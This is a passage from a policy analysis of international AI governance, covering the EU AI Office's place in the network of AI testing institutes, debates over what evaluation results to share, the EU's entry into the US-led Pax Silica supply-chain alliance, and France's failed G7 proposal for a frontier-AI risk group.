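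The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out much that matters for security. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. It gives no advice on interpreting results. It also excludes tests of agents, such as those the AI Office helped run in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next.

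American work shaped the guide more visibly than European law did. The guide builds on a draft by NIST and cites it throughout, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears in a footnote. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code or in other ways. According to the footnote, the code requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the AI Office used the Network's guide to decide whether a company's tests meet that requirement, the guide would begin to have legal effects in Europe, even though it is voluntary.

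### What the institutes can share

Institutes can share test methods fairly easily, but sharing results is much harder. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes, which have the best access to leading developers, should share. She asks whether the information is commercially sensitive, whether it could help someone build a more capable model, and whether a leak could endanger national security.

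On this basis she would share testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. She would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, and the results of tests once a model is on sale. Sharing detailed methods is risky because a technique that brings out a model's dangerous ability in a test can also help a criminal do the same.

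By default, Thurnherr would withhold from the Network test results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' trade secrets (including the trained models themselves), and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. An institute might still share some of this with a trusted ally. This approach would keep the information the European Union needs most, early warning of dangerous models, out of the forum where it has a full seat.

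Canada's institute is more willing to trust the other members. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), proposes openness as the default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. The public should not see, for example, test questions about biological weapons or instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. But an evaluator could send findings about such "jailbreaks" securely to the developer or to government institutions such as the Network's members.

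The two positions are closer than they look, because Canada's institute mainly discusses how to report a finished test, while Thurnherr worries most about unreleased models. Neither proposal is binding. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and still found a marked gap in the exchange of risk information across borders. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public information would not reveal a confidential channel between two security agencies, so some governments may be exchanging more than this suggests.

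### A tester that can impose fines

A further problem is that the AI Office works for the authority that enforces the AI Act. A company that tells Britain's institute about an alarming test result risks some embarrassment. If it tells the AI Office, it may also face a formal investigation, and eventually a fine or an order to withdraw the model. Its lawyers may well advise it to tell the Office no more than the law requires.

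This caution could affect the whole Network. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop confiding in an institute that shares their information too widely. An American developer might tell the British institute less if it thought the institute would pass everything on to the AI Office, which is a regulator. The British institute would then have a reason to exclude the AI Office from its most sensitive exchanges, even if their staff got on well.

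The Commission can demand information about models on the EU market and access to them, so the AI Office does not have to rely on companies' goodwill. An institute without such powers has to ask, and the company can refuse or set conditions. Thurnherr accepts that good relations with companies would matter less if the British and American institutes could compel them to share information. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that evaluators who rely on a company's resources come under pressure even when nobody censors them. An institute that hopes for early access to a company's next model also has a reason to evaluate the current one leniently.

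The reply is strong for models already on sale in Europe but much weaker for models still in the laboratory, because the AI Act exempts research and testing. Warnings are most useful at that stage, and for now the Office would depend largely on what a company or another institute chose to tell it. Legal powers also work best when the regulator knows what to ask for, and an unexpected discovery inside a company may not appear in any document the Office would think to request.

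Having the same body test models and enforce the rules has advantages, because a regulator that runs its own tests can judge whether a company's tests are any good and learns how much work they involve. In February 2026, AI Office staff and the Commission's research service published a paper in *Science* on how to get useful information about risks without overburdening companies, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told Pulse-Z, in *The benchmark game*, that the Office has "state-of-the-art model evaluation capabilities", and pointed to a €9 million tender for outside help with technical evaluation. The Office's modest part in the joint exercises gives other governments little public evidence by which to judge this claim, but does not disprove it.

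Security agencies have other reasons to withhold information. They don't face fines, but they need to know who will read a secret and what may happen to it. If the Commission used an agency's warning to build a case against a company, the company would want to see the evidence. The agency might prefer to tell INESIA, which is led by France's defence secretariat. The Network's mission statement would not then require France to tell the AI Office or the other 26 governments, and the EU's duty of sincere cooperation is weak on intelligence matters. France has also proposed a separate G7 group on frontier AI, and some proposals for a European institute would place testing outside the Commission.

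A smaller step would be to separate testers from enforcers within the AI Office, which already has a unit for AI safety. The Commission could bar the testers from passing on what foreign partners tell them in confidence. But this would be an internal rule that the Commission could later change. A foreign agency would have to trust the Commission to keep it even when the information pointed to a serious breach of the AI Act.

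## Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres. Unlike the testing network, which studies finished models, it deals with the materials and equipment needed to build and run them. The European Union signed the group's declaration in June 2026, three months after France delayed the Commission's mandate. In November, the United States and nine partners, not including the Union, signed a second text that gives more weight to security.

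The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Union had only guest status, as did Taiwan, Canada and the OECD, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

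Earlier US administrations had pursued parts of this agenda separately. The first Trump administration promoted open communications infrastructure in emerging markets from 2018, and the Biden administration launched a Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 and built chip coalitions with allies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica to cover the whole AI economy. He told the Financial Times that groups such as the G7 and G20 are poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. He also wants an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, because he thinks its emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which is also a stated aim of the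 European Union, leads countries to pay for duplicate technology.

### What the signatories agree to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. The signatories encourage partnerships across the whole AI "stack", including minerals, energy, transport, manufacturing, chips, networks, frontier models and software. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by finding reliable suppliers that follow fair market practices. They also intend to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity and to strengthen investment security, which usually means checking foreign buyers of sensitive companies.

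The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". Export controls, which can stop a rival from acquiring technology, are the obvious example. In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology.

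The declaration does not define "trusted partner" or name anyone to decide who qualifies. It has no deadlines, budget, secretariat or voting rules. It does not mention China, although Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing global dependence on China.

Chips, minerals and data centres matter to security because nobody can build or run a frontier model without them. A few countries control much of the supply and can withhold it in a dispute. Europe does not make enough of the most important chips and depends on a supply chain centred on the United States and East Asia, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. China has a strong position in rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla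 corsa all’AI* names them as the first dependency that Washington wants to reduce.

Governments also want to keep some of this equipment away from their rivals. An army that cannot buy advanced chips will find it harder to train models for weapons or cyberattacks. Data centres need protection partly because they hold trained models, and anyone who steals a copy gets the results of expensive research without paying for it.

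Even so, much of the declaration is trade policy, such as its provisions on dumping, which harms manufacturers whether or not anyone misuses AI. Benjamin Bürbaumer, who teaches political science in Bordeaux, argues in infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* that the United States wants to secure the whole chain from raw materials to paying customers. The State Department has always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than semiconductors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but the declaration treats AI mainly as an industry to build. A seat in Pax Silica may help the Union learn of a coming chip shortage, but the declaration includes nothing on testing models, reporting incidents or warning other governments about dangerous models.

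### From guest to signatory

Sweden joined before the Union did, at a signing ceremony with Helberg in Houston on 17 March 2026, according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026). Ten days later Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, asked the member states' ambassadors in COREPER to let the Commission negotiate a non-binding instrument with Washington. Ministers were to confirm the mandate on 30 March, according to Paulic's *European Commission expected to receive green light from Member States*. The ministers meeting that day were responsible for agriculture and fisheries, which is normal because any group of ministers can adopt a decision for the Council once the ambassadors have agreed on it.

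The ambassadors did not reach a decision on the mandate on 27 March. Most governments supported it, but France would have voted against it, according to Paulic in *Semiconductors*, and it went back to a working group. The Council normally decides such matters by qualified majority, so one government should not have been able to defeat the mandate alone. The other governments may have preferred a delay to outvoting one of the largest member states. France has disputed reports that it alone held up the decision, according to The Next Web, and other governments turned out to share some of its concerns.

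COREPER approved the Union's participation on 3 June without discussion, and the Council was to adopt the decision formally on 8 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission had also planned to present on 3 June a package of measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

The European Commission most likely signed the Pax Silica declaration on Tuesday 23 June, though accounts differ. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that a "senior official" had travelled to the United States on Tuesday to sign, according to Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026). XYZ identifies the official as Roberto Viola, director-general for communications and technology, and says he signed at the State Department that day. Regnier also confirmed that the Council had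 given the Commission a mandate. The Commission's own announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), appeared on 25 June, the day the Pax Silica summit opened in Washington, but doesn't give a signing date. The Lithuanian foreign ministry later said the signing took place on the margins of a meeting on 25 June.

Sources also conflict on when member states joined. Several reports from early June list Greece as already a member, but according to To Vima its ambassador signed the declaration only on 23 June. The earlier listings may stem from confusion with a separate economic security declaration that Greece and the United States signed in Athens in November 2025 (To Vima, *Greece, US sign economic security declaration in Athens*). The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) dates the Dutch announcement 23 July, evidently a misprint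 for June.

The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not include Italy in its list of members on 25 June. Italy had signed by 24 August, according to *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a letter from the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs asking the Lithuanian government to approve joining. Lithuania had not yet signed but planned to do so in mid-September, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). Estonia chose the weaker status of observer, which it took on 25 June, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

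| Participant | Position in Pax Silica | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Signatory | 17 March 2026 |
| Finland | Signatory | Before June 2026 |
| European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands | Signatories | 23 June 2026 |
| Estonia | Observer | 25 June 2026 |
| Italy | Signatory | By 24 August 2026 |
| Lithuania | Planning to sign | As of 19 September 2026 |

At least six member states have therefore signed in their own right, alongside the Union. France, which argued hardest about the terms of entry, is not on these lists and so takes part only through the Commission.

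### Dependence or a united front

French officials feared that Pax Silica would mainly serve American economic interests. According to Paulic, they cited its US-centred governance and the risk that American technology would become too dominant. The Next Web reports that France described the project as an attempt to colonise Europe. If European companies build their data centres around American chips and software, changing supplier later may be expensive, which would give Washington more influence over them.

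Some governments also worried that the United States might try to deal with member states separately, and France wanted the Commission to commit more firmly to European unity. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets the US National Security Strategy as treating a fragmented Europe as easier for Washington to manage, and argues that the lack of a cohesive European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining power.

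Germany, Italy and the Netherlands saw the same danger as a reason to join. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* reports that they strongly backed joining so that the Union could present a united front with Washington. Sweden and Finland were already in, so the member states would have been divided even if the Union had stayed out. The Commission also urged governments to join as a bloc instead of one by one, and expected cooperation on supply chains to create opportunities for European firms.

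The united front was only partial, since Germany and the Netherlands also signed individually on the same day as the Union. The Netherlands had a particular reason to want its own seat because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits of advanced chips. The country joined during a dispute over export controls on those machines, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). Dutch authorities license the exports, so the Commission cannot offer Washington Europe's most valuable bargaining asset, and American officials have good reason to discuss ASML directly with the Dutch government.

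### What the Commission promised the governments

The Commission overcame the remaining doubts with a written statement to the Council, reported in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. In it, the Commission said that the Union would take part only in areas of EU competence and that joining would not change the division of powers between the Union and its member states. Existing EU rules would continue to govern export controls and foreign investment screening. The Commission also promised to work with the Council "to maintain EU unity", to inform it regularly, and to seek its guidance on meetings, their outcomes and any change in the initiative's substance.

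These promises gave France much of what it had asked for on procedure. However, the Commission made them to the member states, and they do not bind the United States. Reporting every meeting to the Council would not let the Commission stop Helberg from negotiating separately with Germany or Italy. The Commission also did not promise that member states would stay out of Pax Silica or clear their positions with one another before speaking there.

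The statement also gave an assurance about the Union's "regulatory autonomy", its freedom to make and enforce laws such as the AI Act without American approval. The Commission could give this assurance easily, because the declaration is not legally binding and does not call for any change in law. Pressure on European rules has come from outside the declaration. In April, while the mandate was still pending, Helberg attacked the Union's technology rules for discouraging cooperation with the United States. "We're not willing to be politely silent," he said, according to Nextgov.

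The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries signed at the June summit, takes up the same theme. The signatories aim to champion "a pro-growth regulatory environment" and to explore exporting their AI technology together. In *Эстония присоединилась к возглавляемой США инициативе Pax Silica*, Mussa (2026) reports that Helberg said at the time that the future of AI would belong to whoever built capacity fastest, not to whoever regulated first. Estonia signed the statement although it is only an observer in Pax Silica. The statement is separate from the declaration that the Union joined.

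The Commission reported that the United States had explicitly committed to making Pax Silica complement the G7's work on critical minerals, digital policy and economic security, without duplicating or replacing it. This is hard to reconcile with Helberg's view that the G7 is unsuited to the job. The two groups can formally coexist, but if the most useful talks about chip supply move to Pax Silica, the G7's work will matter less, whatever Washington has promised.

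The Commission said it was joining on the understanding that the EU-US Joint Statement of August 2025 guaranteed European access to advanced semiconductors. It then said it "will seek confirmation" that Washington would provide this access without export restrictions, so it did not yet have that confirmation when this statement went to the governments. The Pax Silica declaration offers only to "endeavor" to provide access. The Union signed it in a month when the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful American models, as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes.

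### Perugini's criticism: no vote in Parliament

The European Parliament had no formal part in this. In *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Perugini argues that the Union committed itself to a lasting American-designed structure without a parliamentary debate or a published impact assessment, and he blames the label "non-binding" for this.

His legal argument starts from the European Chips Act, which Parliament and the Council passed together in 2023. A binding agreement on the same subject would therefore have needed Parliament's consent under Article 218 TFEU. Because governments classified Pax Silica as non-binding, no one had to consult Parliament or seek its consent.

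Perugini relies on the principle of symmetry from *Parliament v Council* (C-658/11), under which Parliament's powers over treaties should match its powers over internal laws. The case concerned a 2011 agreement with Mauritius on handing over suspected pirates captured by the Union's naval force. The Council treated the agreement as purely a matter of foreign policy and did not ask for Parliament's consent. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted this, because Parliament does not make law in foreign policy and so, by symmetry, had no right to approve the agreement. The Court still annulled the Council's decision because the Council had not kept Parliament immediately and fully informed at every stage, as Article 218 requires.

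The judgment supports his argument about consent less than he suggests. The judges were interpreting Article 218 in a dispute over a binding treaty. They did not say that symmetry extends to political declarations, or that the Union must use a treaty when a declaration would do. But the judgment supports his complaint in a way he does not mention. Parliament won the Mauritius case on its right to information under the same article. When a text falls outside Article 218, Parliament loses that right along with its veto, but the Council keeps its control over non-binding texts under the Court's judgment on the Swiss payments in C-660/13.

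Perugini concedes that the Council followed the correct procedure, so the legal reply to him is strong: the declaration created no duties, and Parliament therefore had nothing to ratify. Other signatories have described it the same way. Singapore's digital ministry called it non-binding when the country signed in December 2025 (MDDI, 2025). The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs told its government that the declaration was not an international treaty and would create no rights or obligations under international or national law.

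He argues that governments can become tied to an arrangement without a legal duty to stay. He points to a secretariat function, a proposed $250 million fund for mining critical minerals, and the Foundry School, a training programme set up with Stanford University. A government that pays into the fund would find it awkward to stop. If companies come to expect the training programme's standards, those standards could work like regulation. Countries that never signed may look like less reliable customers when chips are scarce.

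Much of this has yet to happen. Perugini gives no evidence that the Union has paid into the fund, which he calls "proposed". Any contribution from the EU budget would still involve Parliament, which adopts that budget jointly with the Council. Members of Parliament can also hold a debate or question the Commission without waiting for a treaty.

Later events support Perugini more than the declaration's text does. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The declaration contains no such condition. A government that ignored the letter would break no law, but it might lose access to chips or models. Perugini expected this kind of informal obligation, although it came from American pressure and could have reached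 countries outside Pax Silica too.

He proposes that the Commission publish an assessment of how Pax Silica is developing and consider whether it should come under Article 218. Failing that, the Commission could voluntarily refer it to Parliament for debate. He also wants the Council to review the combined effect of joining several US-led frameworks, because he thinks each group of ministers sees only its own part. A voluntary debate seems the easiest of these to defend, because it would require no new reading of the treaties and would take little time compared with the ten weeks the governments had already spent arguing.

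Lithuania's preparations show that a little more openness is possible. Its foreign ministry consulted five other ministries and put the draft text in the national parliament's public database of legislation in June. The public sent no comments, so publication may have changed little, but it gave people a chance to object before the government decided.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed a second declaration at what the State Department called the Pax Silica Founders Retreat. Tulsa Today, which published the full text, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the Union nor any of its member states signed. Not being among the seven founders does not explain their absence, because India, Qatar and the Emirates were not founders either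 and still signed.

The San Francisco Declaration connects supply chains to security much more directly than the first text. The signatories affirm that "economic security is fundamental to national security" and call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour. They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department lists five proposed groups:

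- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of "super intelligence" in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation across the technology stack
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of "super intelligence"

The last of these is closest to the testing network's concerns, since it could discuss stolen models or attacks on data centres, but the declaration does not describe its work further. The first group could matter just as much to Brussels, because a discussion of rules that favour innovation is likely to turn to the AI Act eventually.

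Before the meeting, EU countries raised concerns about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The complaint about definitions has some merit. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge, as well as the components and means of production behind them. These qualify if a hostile actor could use them to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or merely "undue economic leverage" over the participants. ASML's machines would almost certainly qualify, and much ordinary industrial know-how might too. EU export controls, by contrast, rely mainly on a detailed list of items, so companies can check in advance whether they need a licence.

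The term "critical infrastructure" is just as broad. It includes ports, transport, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Threats to it include "the unauthorized exposure of the data" that flows through these systems. The Union's laws on cybersecurity, data protection and foreign investment already cover many of the same assets. American officials could cite a loose common definition when asking Europeans to exclude a Chinese supplier or restrict an export, although it would not override those laws.

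Researchers usually use "super intelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the declaration applies the disputed term to the technology whose supply chains the signatories want to protect now. European law has no such category. The AI Act regulates "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", so European officials would have had to explain how a promise about super intelligence related to either. A footnote in the final text says that for some participants the term "refers to 'artificial intelligence'". This lets each government keep its own vocabulary but leaves the central term with more than one meaning.

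The declaration emphasises national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states, so the Commission has a weaker claim to sign this text on its own than it had in June. The Commission had also promised to consult the Council about any change in the substance of Pax Silica, and adding five working groups with shared security definitions would seem to be such a change. The British or Japanese government could decide for itself whether to sign, but the EU would need the approval of the Council, whose members already disliked three things in the text.

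The harm from delaying signature depends on how soon the working groups begin. The signatories resolved to establish them "among us", which suggests that the Union may have no place in them until it signs, even though it belongs to Pax Silica. By then, the others could already have agreed what counts as sensitive. Key4biz warns that if the operating rules come later, European governments could be coordinating restrictions without equal guarantees of technology or investment. The declaration is non-binding and allocates no money or production capacity, so the Union has not lost any material benefit by waiting.

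Just after the signing, Key4biz cited a report in La Repubblica that the Union, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to join within days. No European signature appears to have been announced by early December. Germany and the Netherlands had signed alongside the Union in June, and Sweden had signed three months earlier. This time all three seem to have waited. That is closer to the unity France had asked for, but it has left every EU government outside the new declaration.

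## The G7 and the French proposal for a group on frontier AI

The Commission joined Pax Silica on an American promise that the alliance would not replace the G7's work. The G7 is older and smaller, and the Union attends every year, whichever country hosts. In the autumn of 2026 France tried to use the G7 to create a high-level group that would test frontier models and share information about their risks and incidents. The United States would not join a common statement on the idea.

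### At the table, but not one of the seven

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) explains that the EU also takes part in the meetings and that the group has no formal powers. The G7 exists mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views. Its declarations are political texts that all participants must accept, so one government can keep a commitment out of them.

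Governments describe the EU's status in different ways. The foreign ministers' declaration of November 2026 (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris*, 2026) names ministers from the seven countries, "along with the High Representative of the European Union". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications goes further in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), which lists the EU last among the "G7 member countries and regions". In practice, the EU attends, speaks and joins declarations.

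The EU does not hold the G7 presidency, which rotates each year among the seven countries: Canada in 2025, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The president calls the meetings, proposes what to discuss and drafts the texts. If the others cannot agree, the president can still publish a summary in its own name. The Commission can argue for an idea in the G7, but it needs a president willing to put the idea on the agenda.

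France, Germany and Italy are members of the G7, and the Union has a place of its own, so together they fill four of the eight places. The other 24 member governments are represented only through the Union. Different officials represent the Union at different meetings. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke at a lunch with AI executives during the leaders' summit at Évian in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. High Representative Kaja Kallas joined the foreign ministers in November.

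### From voluntary reports to a high-level group

Japan launched the G7's main programme on AI, the Hiroshima process, during its presidency in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since February 2025 developers have been able to report publicly on how they follow it. Reporting is voluntary, and developers write the reports themselves. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, counts 19 organisations in the first round of reports, in April 2025, and 31 in the revised round of October 2026, with seven Japanese organisations in each. A wider "Friends Group" of supporters had 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026.

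France began with a modest addition to this, which the United States accepted. On 29 May 2026 the G7 digital and technology ministers met in Paris and adopted the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), which announced discussions under the French presidency with the OECD and members of the testing network. According to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*, the discussions aimed to make different frameworks for assessing AI risks easier to compare.

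By September France's aim had grown. According to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, later told the French Senate that she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to seek commitments to a high-level group. The group would test advanced models and share information on their risks and on incidents. The September meeting was probably informal, since Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* describes the October meeting as the ministers' first since May.

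On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a different design with his G7 counterparts, a "technology stability board" that would assess models before release and check that they were fit for their purpose, according to L'Écho de Laval (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested the week before that such a board could be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. The Commission and the European Central Bank both belong to the Financial Stability Board, so a close copy would have had an obvious place for the Union. In late September no such board existed, and no government had announced one.

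Either version could have given the Union reports that it does not get elsewhere on unreleased models, the models over which the AI Office has the least authority. Companies and security agencies might still have kept the most sensitive reports from a regulator.

### The meeting of 20 October

The digital ministers met online on 20 October. The EU took part, along with all seven countries and the OECD. France then published a chair's statement, which 春夏冬 describes in detail using the Japanese government's translation.

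The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first comes from the models themselves and consists of cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second comes from people who misuse the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers discussed steps developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. The statement also says G7 members need a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them.

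For the practical work, the statement prefers existing bodies to new ones. It points to the testing network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima reports, and international and European standards organisations. The high-level group appears only as one option for closer coordination, and its job is smaller than the one Le Hénanff described to the Senate. It would connect the parts of the G7 that already deal with AI, particularly if a serious development moved quickly across several sectors. A footnote lists four of these:

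- the digital and technology working group
- the cybersecurity working group, made up of national cyber agencies
- the Cyber Expert Group, in which finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities meet
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7 under the French presidency

A group that linked the G7's separate discussions of frontier AI would have been useful even if it never ran a test. If a new model could break into banking software, the financial authorities, the cyber agencies and the diplomats might each discuss it in a separate group, and the digital ministers, who know most about the model's developer, in a fourth. The leaders had already divided the work further at Évian by asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

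France issued the statement as chair, and the participants did not approve it as a joint text. According to 春夏冬, its wording was that the members were "able to consider" several possible measures, which does not commit them to any. Some reports made the outcome sound firmer than it was. Jiji Press wrote that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" and that the ministers would consider common methods of assessing risk.

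### Why the United States declined

According to Le Hénanff, Washington wanted to follow its own approach and was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries. It asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. An anonymous White House official told Politico Europe that the French plan was a vaguely defined framework and that the administration worried about needless bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

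The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Over about a month the idea had taken at least three forms: a group that tests models, a Canadian-style board that judges them before release, and a committee that connects existing groups. These would need very different staff and access to companies. The charge of bureaucracy fits the first two much better than the third, which might have required little more than a list of senior officials and an agreement to call one another.

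The Americans did not seem to dispute the risks. Three weeks later, the US Secretary of State and Kallas joined the foreign ministers' declaration, which has a separate section on advanced AI models.

In Paris, the G7 foreign ministers warned that hostile states and other actors could use frontier AI models for cyberattacks, for crime, or to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, according to *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*. They called for safe, secure and human-centred development, and for more attention to security in AI governance. Their warning is close to the French chair's account of misuse, but they did not create a group or ask any government to hand over information.

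Le Hénanff had run into a similar limit in May, when the digital ministers discussed AI's energy use. She conceded that it would be "highly ambitious" to expect precise and robust action from the United States, but considered it a success that Washington had agreed the issue needed discussion, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

The Commission's role is unclear. The EU attended the October meeting, but neither 春夏冬's account of it nor Le Hénanff's testimony, as UA.News relays it, attributes a position to the Commission. Le Hénanff counted six countries on one side and the United States on the other. A joint statement would probably have required the Commission to seek the Council's approval before the Union joined, as it did for the Seoul texts. Because France decided to publish alone, the Commission did not need that approval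 and the Union did not have to state its position publicly.

The Union's lesser status in the G7 does not explain the outcome. France was a full member and held the presidency, yet it could not create the group either. Full EU membership would have given France another supporter but would not have removed the opposition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop many of the most capable models, are American companies, and the US government had shown in June that it was willing to restrict foreigners' access to such models. A group on frontier AI without the United States would have lacked the government best placed to obtain early warnings.

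The other six G7 members and the Union could still have gone ahead by themselves. With Britain's institute and the Commission's legal powers, they could have compared tests of released models and reported incidents in Europe, but they would have learned little about models that American laboratories had not yet released.

France has kept open the options of working inside and outside the G7. Le Hénanff said that France would pursue the subject in Europe through INESIA and the research institute Inria, and on 9 November it gathered governments and companies behind a Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists neither the United States nor the EU among the first signatories. France also planned to return to the G7 talks in December, the last month of its presidency. The United States, which has already called the proposal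 bureaucratic, then takes the chair, and the proposal will depend on it if still unfinished. The EU will keep its place in the G7 in 2027 but will have less chance of getting the group onto the agenda.

### What the G7 could agree on cybersecurity

The G7 had reached agreement on AI and cybersecurity earlier in the year. France's cyber agency, ANSSI, hosted the cybersecurity working group in Paris on 27 May, and the group issued a declaration on encryption that can withstand quantum computers, advanced AI, telecoms networks and smaller companies.

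The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) says that attackers already use large language models as weapons. AI systems are also targets, because an attacker can corrupt a model, tamper with the software it depends on or steal sensitive data through it. The group's declaration recommends common standards for securing models. Because the group expects AI to find more software flaws, it advises organisations to patch the most critical ones first.

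None of this requires a government to test a model or report an incident. The declaration says that "regulation, policies or guidance" can help "as appropriate", which allows the Union to regulate and the United States to publish advice. It also did not need a new body, since the working group already existed and its members knew one another. The text came before Washington's restrictions in June and the dispute over the French group, but timing alone cannot explain the agreement, because the United States accepted similarly general language on AI again in November.

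The Commission welcomed the declaration and said it was preparing an action plan on AI and cybersecurity to help member states and businesses, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission welcomes the new G7 cybersecurity declaration*. It also intends to keep working with G7 partners on security standards and AI-related cyber risks, according to CADE's *European Commission welcomes G7 declaration on AI and cybersecurity risks*. The Commission could have prepared the action plan without the G7, and its intention to keep working with G7 partners creates no specific duty.

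The financial authorities had produced a similarly cautious text in October 2025. Their Cyber Expert Group encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and deal early with the cyber risks AI may create, according to HM Treasury (2025).

### Guidance from the national cyber agencies

The most practical result of the G7's cyber work is a technical document that Germany and Italy negotiated and the working group published in mid-May 2026. It sets out the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of a system's components. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital or a bank can check its lists to see which of its systems use that component.

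Two member states did this work, and the working group's declaration credits them by name. The declaration has no list of signatories and does not mention the Union, the Commission or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. However, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to draw up a software bill of materials and allows the Commission to specify its format and contents. If the Commission drew on the G7 document in doing so, voluntary guidance would become a legal requirement for products sold across the 27 member states.

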